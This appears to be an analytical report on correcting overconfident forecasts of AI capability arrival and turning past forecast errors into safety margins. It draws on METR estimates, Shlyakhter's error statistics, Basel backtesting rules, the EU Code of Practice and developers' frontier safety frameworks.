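Suppose a forecaster thinks an event will probably come within a few years but might take decades. The forecaster's probability distribution has a long tail on the late side, and its peak comes before its median. If the distribution is lognormal, with a median of five years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm, the most likely date is only 2.6 years away, with a 21% chance that the event happens by then. A forecaster who wrote a story around that date would expect the event to come later about four times in five.

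The scenario's writers had later medians than the scenario itself. In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They gave these estimates ten months after publication, so the estimates don't show exactly what either believed when the scenario came out. But people with such medians should expect roughly that, a pace below 1. We also can't calculate a surprise rate from a single path with no range around it.

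### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project also has a model with full probability distributions, and events soon tested it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, which already included the first reasoning models.

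METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027* and called it "very unexpected". Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed AI's contribution to research among the quantities lagging behind *AI 2027*.

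An outcome above the 96th percentile falls outside a central 90% range, though not necessarily outside a 98% one. The speed-up of 1.7 is itself an estimate, so this isn't a clear miss. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure properly.

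In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), another modeller, concluded that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He also thinks some of the speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through new training methods, and that this would have happened without AI's help.

Lifland and colleagues now think that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their models, applied to much the same news, give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates span more than a year, for an event that may be only a year away, and no single model's range covers the whole span.

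### Choosing between two slopes

Forecasters who use a trend model have to give a reason for expecting a slowdown, which they can otherwise assume unintentionally. In April 2026, the median forecast of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is almost exactly what doubling every seven months gives. The 131-day doubling time that METR published in January would give 5.8 hours, if it also held for 80% horizons. The experts' forecast therefore matched the long-run trend but implied that progress would slow sharply from its recent pace.

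A forecaster can't learn from the model which slope will hold. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would need 2.6 doublings to reach 167 hours. It would get there in about September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in about June 2028 if it doubles every seven. The first date is well before the start of the 80% range that Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025. A planner should therefore work out both dates, and treat the band around each line as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

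## From a surprise rate to a safety margin

A safety margin is extra lead time, or an earlier trigger for action, that a planner adds in case a forecast or measurement is wrong. To set its size, the planner can check whether similar past forecasts tended to be too early or too late, or gave too narrow a range of dates, and correct the current forecast for the same errors. The planner then chooses which date in the corrected forecast to prepare for by weighing the drawbacks of being early against those of being late.

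Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters give a dangerous capability a median arrival time of 36 months from now and a 5% chance of arriving within 18 months. A lognormal distribution is a convenient model for this forecast. It means the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, so arriving in half the median time is as large an error as arriving in twice the median time. The 5th percentile is half the median, so the 95th is double it, or 72 months. The 5th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations below the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42.

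### Moving the forecast or widening it

The planner should shift the forecast if past outcomes fell mostly beyond the same end of the ranges, and widen it if they fell beyond both ends too often. The outcomes' percentiles show how large each correction should be. Each percentile converts to *z*, the number of stated standard deviations from the median. The 50th percentile gives a *z* of 0, the 84th about 1 and the 95th 1.645. A calibrated forecaster's *z* values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average of the past *z* values estimates the bias and their standard deviation estimates the inflation factor.

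In the 2022 tournament, the results on three AI benchmarks fell at the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts. These correspond to *z* values of 1.3, 1.5 and 0.8, which average 1.2. The experts' average was about 0.55. Correcting for biases of these sizes would move the example's median from 36 months to about 22 using the superforecasters' average, or about 29 using the experts'.

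The example will use 24 months, which is between the two but only illustrative. The tournament results were test scores rather than arrival dates, and the same advances in language models drove all three. There is also evidence against changing the forecast this much. Going from 36 months to 24 divides the forecast by 1.5, and when Levermore did that to every forecast in the 2016 survey, they scored worse.

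The superforecasters' three *z* values differ from one another by much less than a calibrated forecaster's normally would. This is only weak evidence that their ranges were too wide, because errors with a shared cause tend to be similar anyway.

A planner can easily correct the same error twice. Suppose a forecaster's ranges are the right width but centred one standard deviation too late. About 26% of outcomes will then fall outside the 90% ranges, nearly all of them early. The right correction is to move the median one standard deviation earlier, which in the example takes it from 36 months to 24 and the 5th percentile from 18 months to 12. A planner who looked only at the surprise rate would instead widen the ranges by a factor of about 1.5. Making both corrections would put the 5th percentile at about 8.5 months, which is too early. The planner should therefore move the old forecasts first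 and then count the outcomes that still fall outside their ranges.

### Calculating the inflation factor

If errors follow a normal distribution, the inflation factor *k* is

*k* = *z*(promised coverage) / *z*(actual coverage)

where *z* is now the number of standard deviations on each side of the centre that would contain the given share of outcomes. Suppose that a forecaster's 90% ranges contained only 60% of outcomes. A true 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, and a true 60% range extends 0.842. The forecaster's ranges were therefore only as wide as true 60% ranges, and *k* is 1.645/0.842, or about 2. In laboratory studies, 20–45% of true values typically fall outside the 98% ranges, which gives a factor of 1.8 to 3.1.

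The same formula gives these factors for some of the records described earlier:

| Forecasts | Promised coverage | Actual coverage | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's respondents, benchmark scores for 2025 | 80% | 81% | 1.0 |
| AI Digest's respondents, AI companies' revenue for 2025 | 80% | 58% | 1.6 |
| Hypermind's forecasters, benchmark scores for 2022 and 2023 | 90% | 50% | 2.4 |
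| Auditors, account balances | 98% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Experts and informed novices, exchange rates | 90% | 40–56% | 2.1–3.1 |

The AI figures rest on very few outcomes: one set of five benchmark scores, one revenue total and another set of six benchmark scores. Hypermind's factor also overstates how much too narrow its ranges were, because all three misses were on the same side. None of the AI records in the table covers when a dangerous capability arrived, so the factor of 2 in the example is a judgment based on other kinds of forecast.

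A short record gives only a rough factor, even if the outcomes are independent. If four of ten 90% ranges miss, the true surprise rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, which gives a factor between 1.1 and 4.9. A planner with so little data would do better to start from a factor based on a larger set of similar forecasts and adjust it slowly as results come in.

Doubling the spread in the example moves the 5th percentile from half the median to a quarter of it, or 9 months, and the 95th percentile from 6 years to 12. If the median also moves to 24 months, the 5th percentile falls to 6 months. This assumes that doubling the spread is still right for the misses that remain after the median moves.

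The correction changes small probabilities far more than large ones. The original forecast gave about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the capability would arrive within 9 months. Doubling the spread raises that chance to 1 in 20.

### Why normal tails are too thin

If errors follow a normal distribution, every range needs widening by the same factor. A planner who finds that the 90% ranges need doubling would then double the 98% ranges too. But large errors are more common than even a widened normal distribution implies.

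In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared old measurements and forecasts with later, more accurate values, and divided each error by the standard deviation stated at the time. For example, the recommended 1961 value for the electron's mass was 3.3 stated standard deviations from the 1990 value. In 340 such pairs from particle and nuclear physics, 15% to 30% of errors were larger than two standard deviations, depending on the type of measurement, compared with the 5% that a normal distribution predicts. About 5% of errors were larger than four standard deviations, compared with a predicted rate of less than 0.01%.

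The pattern was similar for uranium in the soil around a former nuclear materials plant in Ohio, where lawyers had asked for the measurements to be repeated. Errors relative to the stated uncertainty were larger in United Nations forecasts of countries' 1985 populations and in US government forecasts of 1990 energy production and use.

Shlyakhter's explanation is that experts understate their uncertainty by different amounts on different occasions. Let *t* be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. Shlyakhter assumes that *t* is never below 1, because experts are mostly overconfident, and that larger values become rarer in the shape of half a normal curve with a standard deviation of *u*. Each error still comes from a normal distribution, but some of these distributions are much wider than others. Together they produce tails that shrink exponentially, which is much more slowly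 than normal tails do. If *u* is at least 1, the chance of an error of more than *x* stated standard deviations, for *x* of 3 or more, is approximately

*S*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/(0.7*u* + 0.6))

When *u* is 0, the distribution is normal. A *u* of about 1 fitted the physical and environmental measurements best, and a *u* of about 3 fitted the population and energy forecasts.

Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, turned these values into default factors for widening 95% ranges. The factor is 1.9 for a *u* of 1, 3.0 for 2, 4.1 for 3 and 5.2 for 4. They applied the factor of 4.1 to a United Nations forecast that France would have about 58 to 59.7 million people in 2005, which widened the range to 55.2–62.1 million. The actual population was about 61 million, outside the original range but inside the wider one. They published the wider range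 in 1993, so this is a real test, though only one case.

Shlyakhter's model also fits the surprise rates in other fields fairly well. It predicts that about 33% of outcomes fall outside 90% ranges when *u* is 1, and about 55% when *u* is 3. These rates are close to the three to six misses in ten suggested earlier as a starting guess for AI specialists with no track record.

A surprise rate of 40% for 90% ranges corresponds to a *u* of about 1.4. The 90% ranges then need to be widened by a factor of about 2.3, and the 98% ranges by about 2.6. If the planner only doubled them, about 14% of outcomes would still fall outside the 90% ranges and 6% outside the 98% ranges. In the example, with the median still at 36 months, the thicker tails move the 5th percentile from 9 months to about 7.5 and the 1st percentile from 5 months to less than 3.

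A *u* of 3 would put even the 5th percentile less than three months away, so it matters whether AI forecasts are as bad as the population and energy forecasts. The comparison is uncertain because it relies on the assumption that those forecasters' low and high values marked a 68% range. If they meant a narrower range, *u* would be smaller.

However, the analyses left out the worst errors. Shlyakhter and Kammen excluded 31 of 164 countries, where wars, migration or unreliable censuses had produced errors of up to 300 standard deviations. Shlyakhter's *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* leaves out about a quarter of the energy forecasts because their errors were beyond any reasonable range for the model. A planner can't make the same exclusions for AI, because nobody knows in advance which forecasts will fail that badly.

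Shlyakhter also warns that making every assumption pessimistic does not reliably replace this correction. In an example about children's cancer risk from benzene in soil, multiplying the high estimates for each input gave about the same result as a *u* of 1, but this was a coincidence. In other cases, this shortcut might not be cautious enough.

Anyone using a default factor should apply it after finishing the ordinary uncertainty estimate and show it separately. Shlyakhter recommends this so that others can easily undo the correction, since a default factor ignores the quality of the particular study. Ideally, the experts would include the factor themselves.

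### How physicists correct their error bars

The Particle Data Group, which publishes recommended values for the properties of particles, has a rule for widening errors that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) treats each stated error as half the width of a 68.3% range. If *N* measurements of the same quantity disagree more than their errors would explain, the group multiplies the error of their average by a scale factor

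*S* = √(χ²/(*N* − 1))

To find χ², the group divides each measurement's distance from the average by its stated error, squares the results and adds them up. If five measurements have a χ² of 16, then *S* is 2, and the group doubles the average's error but leaves the average unchanged. If *S* is below 1, the group doesn't change the error, so the rule never makes a range narrower.

A planner could calculate a scale factor for AI forecasts today, without waiting for the capability to arrive. But the scale factor measures only disagreement, so it can't detect a bias that the experts share. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. If we treat the experts as separate measurements, the scale factor *S* is about √(0.51/0.49), or 1.02, so the rule would barely widen their ranges. Yet by September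 2026, AI had already passed most of the same experts' central forecasts of the 2030 FrontierMath score.

Some physicists don't use the rule. The Particle Data Group's *Heavy Flavor Averaging Group* (2026) describes a specialist group that reports how consistent the measurements are but doesn't usually enlarge the error when they conflict. According to the blog Science 2.0, the Particle Data Group's own text allows it to make an educated guess at the error, or to give no average, when the disagreement is very large. Likewise, a planner facing forecasts that differ by decades might do better to prepare for each one separately than to calculate a factor.

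### How bank regulators use a count of failures

Bank regulators can count how often forecasts turn out wrong. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a rule for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank's actual loss should exceed only 1% of the time. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed its estimates two or three times over 250 trading days.

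The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, raises the multiplier on a bank's capital requirement as failures increase. The last column below shows the increase needed to restore 99% coverage if losses were normally distributed.

| Failures in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over 1.50 | Increase needed with normal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | None | – |
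| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% | 13% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% | 22% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 | Red | 2.00 | 33% | 33% |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says that the increases in the multiplier are generally meant to restore 99% coverage, and that concern about fat tails was an important factor in choosing them. But the increases almost exactly match those a normal distribution would imply, so they leave little extra room for fat tails. Banks do have another margin, because even a bank with a perfect record has a multiplier of 1.50 rather than 1.

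The rule can't reliably separate good models from bad ones, even with 250 results. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of failing five or more times and entering the amber zone. A model that covers only 98% of outcomes has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The committee therefore uses three zones instead of a single pass mark, and it expects supervisors to ask the bank for more information when a model lands in the amber zone.

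AI forecasters have much shorter records. For ten 90% ranges, the committee's method would start the amber zone at three misses and the red zone at six. A forecaster whose ranges miss 40% of the time would still have a 17% chance of landing in the green zone. These figures assume independent outcomes, as the committee's do, but AI results are often correlated.

Some other parts of the rule would suit AI even with little data. If a bank can't calculate its result for a day, that day counts as a failure, which gives the bank a reason to keep its measurements working. A developer could count a capability test it couldn't run as a surprise. Banks must also explain every failure in writing. If a model ends up in the red zone, the supervisor may stop the bank from using it. The equivalent for a developer would be to stop relying on the forecast and prepare as if the capability could arrive at any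 time.

### Choosing a date from the costs

A corrected forecast still doesn't say which date to prepare for. That depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose that each month a safeguard is late costs *L*, and each month it is ready before anyone needs it costs *E*. Let *F* be the probability that the capability arrives before the target date. Moving the target a month later costs an extra *L* with probability *F*, and saves *E* with probability 1 − *F*. At the best date these balance, so *F* × *L* = (1 − *F*) × *E*, and

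*F* = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

If being a month late is 19 times as bad as being a month early, *F* is 1/20, and the planner should aim for the 5th percentile. The table shows the example's target dates under this rule, in months from now. "Moved" means a median of 24 months, and "widened" means double the spread, with normal tails.

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Percentile to plan for | Original forecast | Moved | Widened | Moved and widened |
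|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 36 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 25th | 27 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| 9 | 10th | 21 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 19 | 5th | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 99 | 1st | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

If being early and being late are equally bad, only the forecast's median matters to the planner, not its spread. The spread matters more as being late becomes worse relative to being early. When being late is 19 times as bad, doubling the spread brings the date forward by more than moving the median to 24 months does.

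The cost ratio is as uncertain as the forecast. With the widened forecast, a ratio of 5 gives a date about 16 months away, and a ratio of 50 gives one about 6 months away. No study described here measures the ratio for an AI safeguard, so the ratio of 19 is also illustrative.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives arguments for both high and low ratios. If transformative AI arrives before anyone has prepared, companies could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives late, the evaluation teams and monitoring built too early would still be useful. But early rules can also burden small companies, discourage research and hinder defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. An appeal to catastrophe could also justify almost any amount of spending.

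For dangerous capabilities, RAND favors assuming the shorter plausible timelines, because it expects being caught unprepared to be far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. That seems right for measures such as testing, whose burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent. It is less clear for measures that would delay useful products, so a developer may need a different ratio for each safeguard.

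The rule also assumes that the harm grows steadily with each month of delay. For some dangers, most of the harm might come from being late at all. If being late is as bad as being ready 100 months early, however long the delay, the planner should be ready by the time the chance of the capability arriving in a given month, if it hasn't already, reaches 1%. In the widened forecast this happens after about 7 months, compared with 9 under the ratio of 19.

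When work on a safeguard has to start depends on the target date and how long the safeguard takes to build. If it takes 12 months and the planner wants it ready by the 5th percentile, the original forecast leaves 6 months before work has to start. If the inflation factor is above about 1.6, the 5th percentile is less than 12 months away and work should start now, so the planner only needs to know whether the factor is above that threshold. If the median is really 24 months, work should start now even if the forecast isn't widened.

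If the safeguard can't be built by the target date, some other protection, such as limiting who can use the model, is needed from that date until the safeguard is ready.

### Whether past errors predict future ones

All these corrections assume that new forecasts will be about as wrong as old ones. The energy forecasts offer limited support for this. Shlyakhter compared US government forecasts for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, and found that their errors, measured in stated standard deviations, had very similar distributions. The later forecasts had smaller errors, but also narrower ranges. However, all three sets concern the same year, so an unusual 1990 would have affected them all.

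Over a longer period, the errors did change. Extreme errors were more frequent in 2005–2014 than in the previous decade for 15 of 17 quantities in the same series of energy forecasts, such as oil production and the price of natural gas. For ten of the quantities, all the extreme overestimates since 1985 were in 2005–2014. The causes probably included the financial crisis and the spread of fracking. An inflation factor based on the years before 2005 would have been too small for the following decade.

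In Colson and Cooke's expert panels, giving more weight to experts who had done well on some questions usually improved the combined score on others. This shows that some experts are consistently better than others. But each panel's questions came from the same field and the same sitting, so the result doesn't show that a whole field's errors stay the same size for years.

So far, the factor seems unstable for AI. It was about 2.4 for Hypermind's benchmark forecasts for 2022 and 2023, and about 1 for AI Digest's respondents in 2025. The difference may be due partly to who was forecasting and partly to luck. A planner who had doubled the 2025 benchmark ranges because of Hypermind's record would have made them too wide.

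Given this instability, a planner should try several factors. With the median at 36 months, the example's 5th percentile is 18 months away with a factor of 1, 9 months with a factor of 2 and 4.5 months with a factor of 3. If the right action is the same in all three cases, the planner doesn't need a better estimate. If it differs, the planner can start with steps that are easy to reverse.

The direction of a bias may be even less stable than its size, as the errors on the virology test and the laboratory trial suggest, since they ran in opposite directions. Shlyakhter found that errors in the energy forecasts were roughly symmetric, with no large bias, so the right correction was to widen the forecast ranges. A planner should therefore need stronger evidence to shift a forecast up or down than to widen its range.

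### From benchmark scores to rare and distant events

Nearly all the scored AI forecasts covered four years or less, and most covered about a year. The example covers three years, but many plans depend on forecasts of ten years or more. None of the forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive have been settled except the earliest, which were wrong. RAND's review notes that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. It also describes an analysis by Armstrong and Sotala (2015), who couldn't distinguish experts' predictions of AI timelines from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had failed.

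Evidence from other fields suggests that the factor should be larger for forecasts made further ahead, as it was for economists forecasting more than a year ahead. The factor of 1 from one-year benchmark forecasts is therefore probably too low for a capability expected in three years. The energy forecasts were made three to seven years ahead, closer to the example, and needed a factor of about 4. But their ranges had no stated probabilities, so the data leave a wide choice of factor for the example, perhaps from 1.5 to 4.

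Forecasters can get evidence sooner by predicting intermediate results. A forecaster who expects the capability in 36 months could also predict scores on related tests in 6 and 12 months. If those scores arrive in half the expected time, the planner has some reason to move the main forecast earlier. RAND recommends tournaments on intermediate milestones for a similar purpose. Early results help check whether the middle of the forecast is roughly right, but they are much weaker evidence about the 5th percentile, because a sudden advance might not show up in them.

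The method doesn't work for the probability of a rare event, such as the 0.3% chance that forecasters gave to a major human-caused epidemic in 2028. A single probability has no range to widen. To check a 0.3% forecast, a planner would need about 1,000 similar forecasts to expect even three events. Good forecasts of test scores wouldn't help much either, since the 2022 tournament found almost no relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

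A planner can still use the method for part of the problem, by correcting the forecast range for when AI can help someone make a virus. The planner can't use AI forecasting records to correct estimates of whether anyone would then use that capability to cause an epidemic, because that depends on people's intentions and on other defences.

### Forecasters who have already updated

Forecasters learn from their misses, so a correction based on old forecasts may repeat a correction they have already made. Suppose the forecasters in the example notice that their predicted dates have been too late and move their median from 36 months to 24. A planner who still applies the old correction will get a median of 16 months. With double the spread, the 5th percentile would be 4 months instead of 6.

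This is a realistic danger for AI. Hypermind's forecasters and the expert panel's superforecasters both raised their forecasts after underestimating progress, and people who answered the 2025 survey after the o3 announcement overestimated progress on FrontierMath. Forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. RAND's review reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved an estimate for artificial general intelligence from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. A year later, the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts earlier again.

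The Basel rule reduces this problem by counting only the most recent 12 months. A bank that improves its model loses the penalty once the old failures drop out of the count. AI forecasters produce too few results in a year for a planner to copy this exactly, but the planner could at least separate forecasts made before a major revision from those made after it. Asking forecasters what allowance they have already made for past errors would also help. Their answer can't be scored, but it may show that the planner's correction duplicates theirs.

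Forecasters seem to correct their medians more readily than their ranges, as Hypermind's forecasters did with MATH. If this is typical, a planner should stop adjusting the median once forecasters have revised it, unless new results keep arriving early. The planner should keep the wider range until the forecasters' record is long enough to show that they don't need it.

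## Margins in developers' safety frameworks and in law

European rules for the most capable AI models already call for both a safety margin and a forecast. Companies that provide these models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but each company that signs must write a safety framework that divides every serious risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

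### What the EU Code requires

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, using a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the risk itself (the model may improve after the assessment), about the assessment, and about how well the safeguards work. The Code's two examples of what a signatory might consider about the assessment are tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

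The second example would make a surprise rate directly relevant, but because it is only an example, a signatory could comply without ever counting how often its earlier assessments were wrong. The Code also doesn't specify how large the margin must be, only that it be "appropriate". Still, a company with a known record of wrong assessments would find it hard to justify a small margin.

The phrase refers to assessments of models, not forecasts of dates. The relevant surprise rate would be how often a company judged a model to be below a tier and later found that it was above. If a company made ten such judgments, each with 95% confidence, and three were wrong, its surprise rate would be 30% instead of the expected 5%. Three or more errors would have only about a 1% chance of occurring if the judgments were well calibrated and independent.

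The Code also requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code doesn't link these estimates to the safety margin. However, if signatories can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, they must act before going ahead with it.

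These estimates could become a record of how well companies forecast. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing the rules, an unredacted copy of their framework and of every update. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If each company gave estimates for four risks, the office could score 20 to 60 forecasts, though a single advance could make many of them wrong at once.

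However, the Code allows ranges without probabilities, which the office couldn't score. The office may also lack the staff to do the scoring. The same experts complained that nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI development, and asked the Commission to set up a foresight unit. Outsiders can't do the scoring instead, because companies have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

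### What triggers a new assessment

Developers' frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and successive versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | What triggers an assessment | Margin below the threshold |
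|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last report; release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No fixed size |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model for release; a much more capable agent, even for internal use; a significant change in how people can use a model; an unexpected jump in ability | Treats a threshold as crossed if it can't rule that out |
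| Google DeepMind | Regular tests of its strongest models; signs of an exceptional gain in ability | An alert threshold, and safeguards applied before the critical level |

Anthropic used to time its full assessments partly by computing power. From October 2024, it assessed a model whenever the model's effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after the main training. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

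OpenAI also uses forecasts to decide when to test. If its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it schedules an assessment during development. A forecast that places the risk too late in development could therefore delay the test that would have exposed the error.

### From a sixfold buffer to case-by-case judgment

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tests were supposed to show that a model would need at least six times more effective compute to reach a threshold. How much time this buffer gives depends on the pace of progress. A footnote in the 2026 policy uses an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes about 10 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about 5 months.

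Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that it had never designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold gap, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the danger minimal at the time but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

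After that, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, including informal estimates of how further development would change the results. Since February 2026 it has instead published risk reports explaining its evidence and reasoning. In the policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for its automated research category, but it doesn't set any.

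Anthropic's reason for dropping the number is only partly convincing. If nobody can calculate the right buffer, a figure of six may give false confidence. But greater uncertainty usually calls for a larger margin, and people can check whether the company kept to a number, even a rough one. Anthropic could report its own lapse because the policy had named a figure.

OpenAI's margin grows with uncertainty, but the company doesn't put a number on it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California law and the EU Code, describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on a model's ability. It should therefore act earlier when its tests establish less. However, OpenAI doesn't define how unlikely a crossing must be before it counts as ruled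 out. A company that accepted a 20% chance of being wrong would act much later than one that accepted 1%.

The same document gives no dates for reaching higher tiers, although METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that follow the Code has a section for such dates. The document is only the public summary, so OpenAI may have given its estimates to the AI Office privately.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to flag when a model might be reaching a critical level. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) still described these tests as central and said it applied safeguards before models reached critical levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for some types of risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework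 for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets its margin from a record of past forecasting errors. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the purposes of its first framework, but the 2025 version has no procedure for scoring the forecasts. Anthropic comes closer because its risk reports must review some earlier decisions in light of new information, and it promises to grade its progress towards public safety goals. If it attached probabilities to its expectations about future models, it could also use these reviews to calculate a surprise rate.

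### Four responses to frequent surprise

A developer that is often surprised can start building safeguards earlier, lower the threshold for action, test more often, or tie its duties more to its models' measured abilities and less to forecasts. These responses address different errors.

| Response | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start safeguards earlier | The capability arrives sooner than forecast, or the safeguard takes longer to build | The developer prepares for the wrong danger |
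| Lower the trigger | Tests understate ability, or ability grows before the developer can respond | Tests miss the capability entirely |
| Test more often | Ability jumps between tests | Every test has the same fault, or the safeguard takes too long to build |
| Tie duties to measured ability | The forecast date is wrong in either direction | The measurement comes too late |

OpenAI already promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding whether it has. But it is hard to know in advance what to build. Anthropic used to specify the controls that future models would need, and found such lists too rigid. Starting early is therefore safest for protections useful against many dangers, such as better security and monitoring.

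A lower trigger has to allow for the time a developer needs to notice a problem and respond. Suppose a model's ability rises steadily with effective compute, which grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example. The developer tests every six months, takes a month to analyse the results and then needs six months to build a safeguard. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, and the safeguard is ready 13 months later. By then effective compute has grown by a factor of 9^(13/12), or about 11, so the trigger must be below the threshold by at least that factor of effective compute.

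| Developer's practice | Longest delay | Buffer at normal pace | Buffer at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, then builds the safeguard | 13 months | 11× | 117× |
| Tests every three months, then builds the safeguard | 10 months | 6× | 39× |
| Tests every six months, with the safeguard already built | 7 months | 3.6× | 13× |
| Tests every three months, with the safeguard already built | 4 months | 2.1× | 4.3× |

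The delays are illustrative, but they show that choosing a buffer means forecasting how fast AI will improve. Doubling the pace squares the buffer the developer needs. A developer that sized its buffer for the normal pace would then fall far short if it still had to build the safeguard, but less so if the safeguard were ready. These figures also leave out errors in the tests. If a test could understate a model's ability by the equivalent of a factor of two in effective compute, every buffer would have to double.

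In this example, testing more often helps less than having the safeguard ready. It may also make each test worse, as Anthropic found. A developer could reduce this problem by running quick automated tests often and thorough ones less often. Similarly, signatories to the EU Code run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set time or amount of training compute, and a full assessment before release.

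### When measurement lags

Most developers already tie duties to measured ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most set capability thresholds and compare test results with them. The advantage over forecasting is that the developer avoids unnecessary restrictions if a capability comes three years later than expected, and the duties begin early if it comes early.

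But the developer has to find out in time what its AI can do. The biology experts who thought AI was years away from matching top virologists had no test result showing they were wrong. A duty that depended on such a result would not have applied until somebody ran the test.

Tests can also become less informative just as they become more important. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised to report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for a firm answer about the threshold.

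A measurement can leave a lot of uncertainty about whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold, as Anthropic's current threshold for automated research shows. One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, if that help is plausibly a large part of the reason and seems likely to cause further acceleration. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times. If we treat this as a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, there is about an even chance that the true figure is above two. For Anthropic to be 95% confident that the figure was below two, METR's central estimate would have had to be about 1.3, with the same relative uncertainty. METR may have used a different baseline from Anthropic's, so this calculation can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

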